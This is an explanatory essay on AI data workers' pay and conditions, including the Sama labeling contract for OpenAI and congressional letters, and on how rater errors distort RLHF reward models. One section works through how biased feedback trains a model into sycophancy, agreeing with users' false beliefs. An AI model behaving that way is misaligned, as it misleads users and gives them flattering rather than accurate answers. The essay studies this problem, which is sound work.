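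Long instructions aren't necessarily clear. The journalist Josh Dzieza got 43 pages of directives when he signed up to label clothing for Scale AI, according to Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). Rules that detailed take time to learn, which supports Kauffman's point about skill, but employers don't always provide that time. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

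### Workers who use chatbots

Someone paid by the piece can also save time by pasting the task into a chatbot. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that this threatens the quality of data from crowdwork platforms, and that filtering out machine-written answers won't solve the problem. They blame systems that put speed and scale ahead of people's own motivation to do the work.

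A chatbot's answer may be better than the worker's answer it replaces. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT classified tweets more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, and models have improved greatly since. Turkopticon's *Beware the Hype* (2023) objects that sorting tweets is only a small part of data work and that people still have to judge what is appropriate or respectful. If a requester wants to know what people think, even a sensible answer from a chatbot is the wrong data. The newsletter article *Some crowdworkers are using ChatGPT to generate data* adds that models tend to get worse as the share of machine-written material in their training data grows, although developers sometimes deliberately train a small model to imitate a larger one.

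The damage depends on how many workers use chatbots without disclosing it, and on which tasks. Requesters who know an answer came from a chatbot can check it or decide not to pay human rates for it. Undisclosed use takes away that choice and weakens the usual method of catching mistakes.

### Can more workers correct the errors?

That method is redundancy, in which the requester gives the same item to several people and takes the most common answer. Suppose three workers independently choose between two labels, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time if each worker is right 70% of the time, and 97.2% if each is right 90% of the time.

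This is a serious reply to the claim that bad conditions ruin data. Hiring three workers instead of one triples the cost, just as the extra dollar did in the proofreading experiment. If each worker is 70% accurate, hiring three adds 8.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the extra dollar. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an engineer could reasonably prefer three cheap labels to one from a well-paid worker.

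The calculation works only if the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is still right 90% of the time, but half of their errors come from a misleading instruction that causes everyone to mislabel the same 5% of items. The majority is then right only 94.2% of the time, with about twice as many errors as before. Adding workers can't raise the accuracy above 95%, because they will all agree on the wrong answer for those items, and the requester may take that agreement as a sign of quality.

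Chatbots can have the same effect. If two of the three workers paste the item into the same model and get the same answer, they outvote the third, so the majority label is as accurate as the model. Even workers who decide for themselves may favor the same answer if the platform shows them a suggested label first. Course material from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) cites research by Beck and colleagues showing that an AI's answer can bias labelers.

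Workers can also make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that some annotators wrongly mark African American English as offensive. If each worker has only a 40% chance of reading such a sentence correctly, a majority of three will be right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse. Paying the same three people more would not help much. The requester would need someone who knows the dialect, or instructions that warn about the mistake.

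### Better data is not the only reason to pay people

The practical case for better conditions is therefore stronger for some changes than for others. Clear instructions, relevant skill tests and someone to answer questions address errors that voting can't remove. Higher pay helps on some tasks but has no measurable effect on many others, at least in the short run.

The moral case doesn't depend on those results. AI Insights owed its workers for the HITs they completed properly, whether or not paying them would have improved the next batch. An advocate who relied on data quality alone would also have to accept that the proofreading experiment is a reason to keep workers afraid of rejection, and that a sufficiently accurate chatbot would be a reason to stop hiring them.

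## What does her argument mean for AI ethics and for human feedback used in safety training?

Making AI products safer can harm the data workers who do it. In a 2023 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kauffman and Adrienne Williams gave the example of workers in Kenya, some taking home as little as $1.32 an hour, who labeled violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT could filter it out. Kauffman and Williams wrote that this made the product safer for consumers and more profitable for its maker, OpenAI, while the workers suffered trauma.

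### Sama and OpenAI

The facts come from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation based on interviews with four of the workers, payslips and hundreds of pages of company documents. OpenAI began sending passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT.

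The workers and Sama disagree about the conditions. Three employees said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Perrigo put take-home pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the most. All four workers described lasting mental harm and said counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, one-on-one or in groups. The Condia reports that Sama has also said it pays almost double what other moderation firms in East Africa do.

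OpenAI confirmed that the work had contributed to ChatGPT and called labeling harmful material a necessary step. It said that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty and would have limits on their exposure. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports that some of the workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate both companies, saying they had post-traumatic stress disorder.

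The evidence on pay is strong, since Sama's own lowest figure is only 14 cents above Perrigo's. The evidence on trauma comes from fewer people and can't show how many of the three dozen workers were harmed, but it is hard to dismiss given what they were reading.

Better pay would have cost OpenAI little. It paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Doubling the lowest take-home wage would have added $1.32 an hour, or about 11%, before any extra tax. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at the agreed rate, so the raise would have cost roughly $16,000.

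Ending the work also cost the workers income. Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot in which it collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the text labelers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff such material, the workers replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

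Kauffman had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Her article with Williams describes a Mechanical Turk task that contained graphic images of suicide, with no warning and not even a hotline number afterward. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design tasks involving harmful content, describes how they disclose such risks as "ad hoc" and finds that crowdwork platforms give disclosure little structural support. Someone still has to read or view the material, but a warning would let workers decide whether to take the task.

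### From comparisons to behavior

The Sama labels trained a filter. People's judgments also shape what a chatbot writes in the first place, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

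Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%. If a share *p* of people choose A, the implied gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

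Suppose 90% of people prefer A, so the correct reward gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. If tired or hurried raters randomly record the wrong choice 20% of the time, the share of labels favoring A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the inferred gap falls to 1.05. Collecting more labels would make the 74% more precise but would not correct the error. The reward model still ranks A above B, and a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original figure, since (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90.

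Rating errors are more dangerous when they lean the same way. Suppose a user states a false belief, answer A corrects it, and answer B agrees with it. On careful reflection, 60% of raters would choose A, but one in five of those picks B because agreement is pleasant to read, and nobody switches from B to A. Only 48% of the labels then favor A, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

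The third step can magnify the mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyze how training on feedback can make a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. In its idealized form, the third step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. The table applies this formula to the example, with β set at 10 and an original model that gives each answer half the time.

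| Labels | Share choosing A | Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | How often the trained model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 | 1.7% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 8.2% |
| One in five choices of A moved to B | 48% | −0.08 | 69% |

A reward gap of 0.08 in favor of agreement is enough to make agreement the usual answer. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such gaps were common and changed behavior in every configuration they tried. They also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, but the developer must know which bias to look for.

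### Do working conditions bias the feedback?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, come closest to connecting this problem with Kauffman's. They propose that sustained stress could change what raters reward, perhaps making them favor answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. Raters at one company may have the same quotas and see the same disturbing material, so their judgments could shift together. Strain from moderation tasks might also carry over when workers compare chatbot answers.

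This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The two researchers acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labeling, with much less from preference ranking. Datasets seldom record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier exposure to harmful content, so outsiders can't easily check.

Other recent research does show that feedback depends on who gives it and how they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which the same person had rated similar or identical items. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

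In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a lean toward permissiveness, but carelessness could explain part of it. If most prompts are clearly harmful, careless scores scattered over a scale that stops at 100 will pull the average down. Either way, the errors do not cancel out. The researchers could not predict inconsistency from raters' demographics, politics, psychology or behavior, and they reject "bad annotators" as the explanation. They did not compare working conditions, and they leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

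Differences between groups of raters also carry over into the model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers trained models directly on the ratings, women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than men's. Keeping every rating, including those that disagreed, reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. A company can therefore hire a varied workforce and still lose much of the benefit if it reduces their ratings to a majority vote.

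Raters have less freedom than these studies might suggest, because companies tell them what to prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences." The labelers influenced the model, but the researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing labelers.

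Together these studies give safety researchers a reason to care about how feedback is produced. They do not establish that low pay or poor treatment makes a model less safe, and the experiments on pay and quality suggest that any effect would vary with the task.

### Is the labor still needed?

In her September 1, 2026 essay on the closure of Mechanical Turk, Kauffman wrote of its workers, "Their labor is still needed." AI developers now have several ways to use less of it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI approach, people write a set of principles, and a model judges answers against them. The model's choices can replace human comparisons in training the reward model. When a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass tests, the developer can reward correct answers without human ratings.

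Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published the same day as Kauffman's essay, supports her view that people are needed. Anthropic trained these models partly on data from other models and aimed for behavior that matches its written constitution, but it still hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behavior). The company says it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but the passage gives no pay rates. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe human feedback as central to safety training, though they expect it may become less important overall.

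The people who give human feedback are changing. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes freelance software engineers, hired through the data company Snorkel, who compare code from two models and choose the better code. Each task takes about an hour. The engineers did not know which versions of the models they were judging, so specialists can also work without knowing exactly what they are helping to build.

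AI also checks data workers' output. In *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, an operations lead at Scale AI told the investor research site Sacra that an AI system reached 85% accuracy in quality control after the team divided each judgment into 25 to 30 criteria. The system sends suspicious items to human specialists. This is one employee's account, but it describes a plausible division of labor in which people review fewer, harder items.

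Kauffman is therefore right about the labor, though the people who used to do it may not get the new work. In Kenya, after moderators sued over their treatment, Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but kept doing work such as AI data labeling, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*. When Meta ended that contract too, it said that Sama had not met its standards and that Meta's future moderation would rely more on AI, according to Shore Africa's *Meta drops Sama, leaving 1,100 Kenyan workers facing layoffs* (2026).

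Replacing human feedback with AI feedback also has a safety drawback. An AI judge may repeat the same mistake on every similar item, and developers need some independent human judgments to discover it. But the substitution does spare people from reading the graphic passages that a detector handles.

### What she asks of lawmakers

Kauffman wants data workers to have legal protection and a say in AI policy. In 2023, she and Williams called for labor organizations to sanction companies when workers file complaints of unfair practices. They also called for sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry, to cover gig workers where the law allows it. They thought it wasn't feasible at that point to unionize hundreds of thousands of people across some 200 countries. They wanted politicians to consider a universal basic income, without cutting existing social programs, and tax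 incentives for companies that refuse to replace workers with AI.

The last proposal fits badly with the Sama case. A tax break without exceptions would reward a company for having people read descriptions of child abuse when a machine could do it. A rule on exposure, pay and medical care would address the harm more directly.

In a September 2023 letter to nine AI companies, members of Congress took up much of Kauffman's agenda. They asked how the companies set pay for piecework, whether suspended workers could appeal to a human, and what help the companies offered people who handled traumatic content (Sen. Markey's office, 2023). The letter counted contractors and platforms as part of each company, so OpenAI could not have answered just by pointing to Sama. The lawmakers also argued that workers expected to screen out dangerous chatbot answers may have little time to judge them. This safety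 concern is reasonable, but their source for it, a social media post by the union AWU-CWA, is weak evidence.

Kauffman welcomed the letter in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter* (Kauffman and Hanna, 2023). Her own statement addressed low pay, mass rejections and Amazon's refusal to work with Turkopticon on a solution. Her colleague Alex Hanna argued there that chatbots depend on "massive human intervention".

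The companies had until October 11 to reply. Later that month, Turkopticon, DAIR and 22 other organizations wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the companies had "failed to adequately answer." Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer* asked Congress to prioritize data workers' health, safety and wages, protect organizing, and restrict surveillance at work. Scale AI told the magazine Computer Weekly that it had responded to Congress, and Microsoft said it had nothing to share. The other seven companies did not reply to the magazine, according to *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers*, but they may still have replied to Congress. Representative Jayapal's office did not say whether she was satisfied with the answers.

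The groups sent their letter as Schumer opened a closed-door forum on AI. Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress* lists the forum's participants as 12 industry executives, five academics, three people from civil society and one labor leader. In the same press release, Kauffman said AI policy discussions should be "led by workers, not billionaires who profit from them." Data workers have a strong claim to lead on rules for their own pay and treatment, because they know things about these that executives don't. Their claim is weaker on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, where users and the wider public also have a stake. In 2026 Kauffman asked citizens to contact their representatives about the people behind AI.

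### Ethics and safety advocates

People in AI ethics tend to focus on harm that existing systems cause, including discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. AI safety researchers try to make models behave as intended and to prevent accidents and misuse, including future catastrophes. The two groups have often competed for attention. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected current ones, including the exploitation of workers.

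Kauffman did not write that reply. She takes no position on whether AI could cause human extinction in her article with Williams or her September 2026 essay, and working at DAIR doesn't commit her to her colleagues' views. She could consistently believe that the risk is serious and that the people helping to reduce it deserve decent pay.

The disagreement is mainly over priorities. A safety team with a fixed budget may prefer AI feedback to human feedback because it is cheaper and spares people from disturbing material, while a labor advocate will ask what happens to the people who lose that work. More adversarial testing may make a model safer but also expose more workers to its worst output.

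None of the 24 signers of the 2023 letter to Schumer was an organization mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. By 2026 there was more common ground on labor in general. The Future of Life Institute added its name to a letter to Congress organized by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, after they had submitted it. Data & Society signed both letters. But the text of the second, in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), is about employers who use AI on their staff and the right of states to regulate the technology, and never mentions data workers. Limits on workplace surveillance might help someone employed to rate chatbot answers, but the letter makes no request about traumatic content, rejected work or independent contractors who train AI.

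Safety researchers and labor advocates share a more specific interest in the records that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found missing from feedback datasets. If companies recorded how long raters worked, how much time they had for each item and what they had already seen, researchers could test whether working conditions bias a model. Advocates could use the same records to check companies' claims about the work. The records would need to protect raters' identities, and workers would need assurance that employers would not use the records as another form of surveillance.
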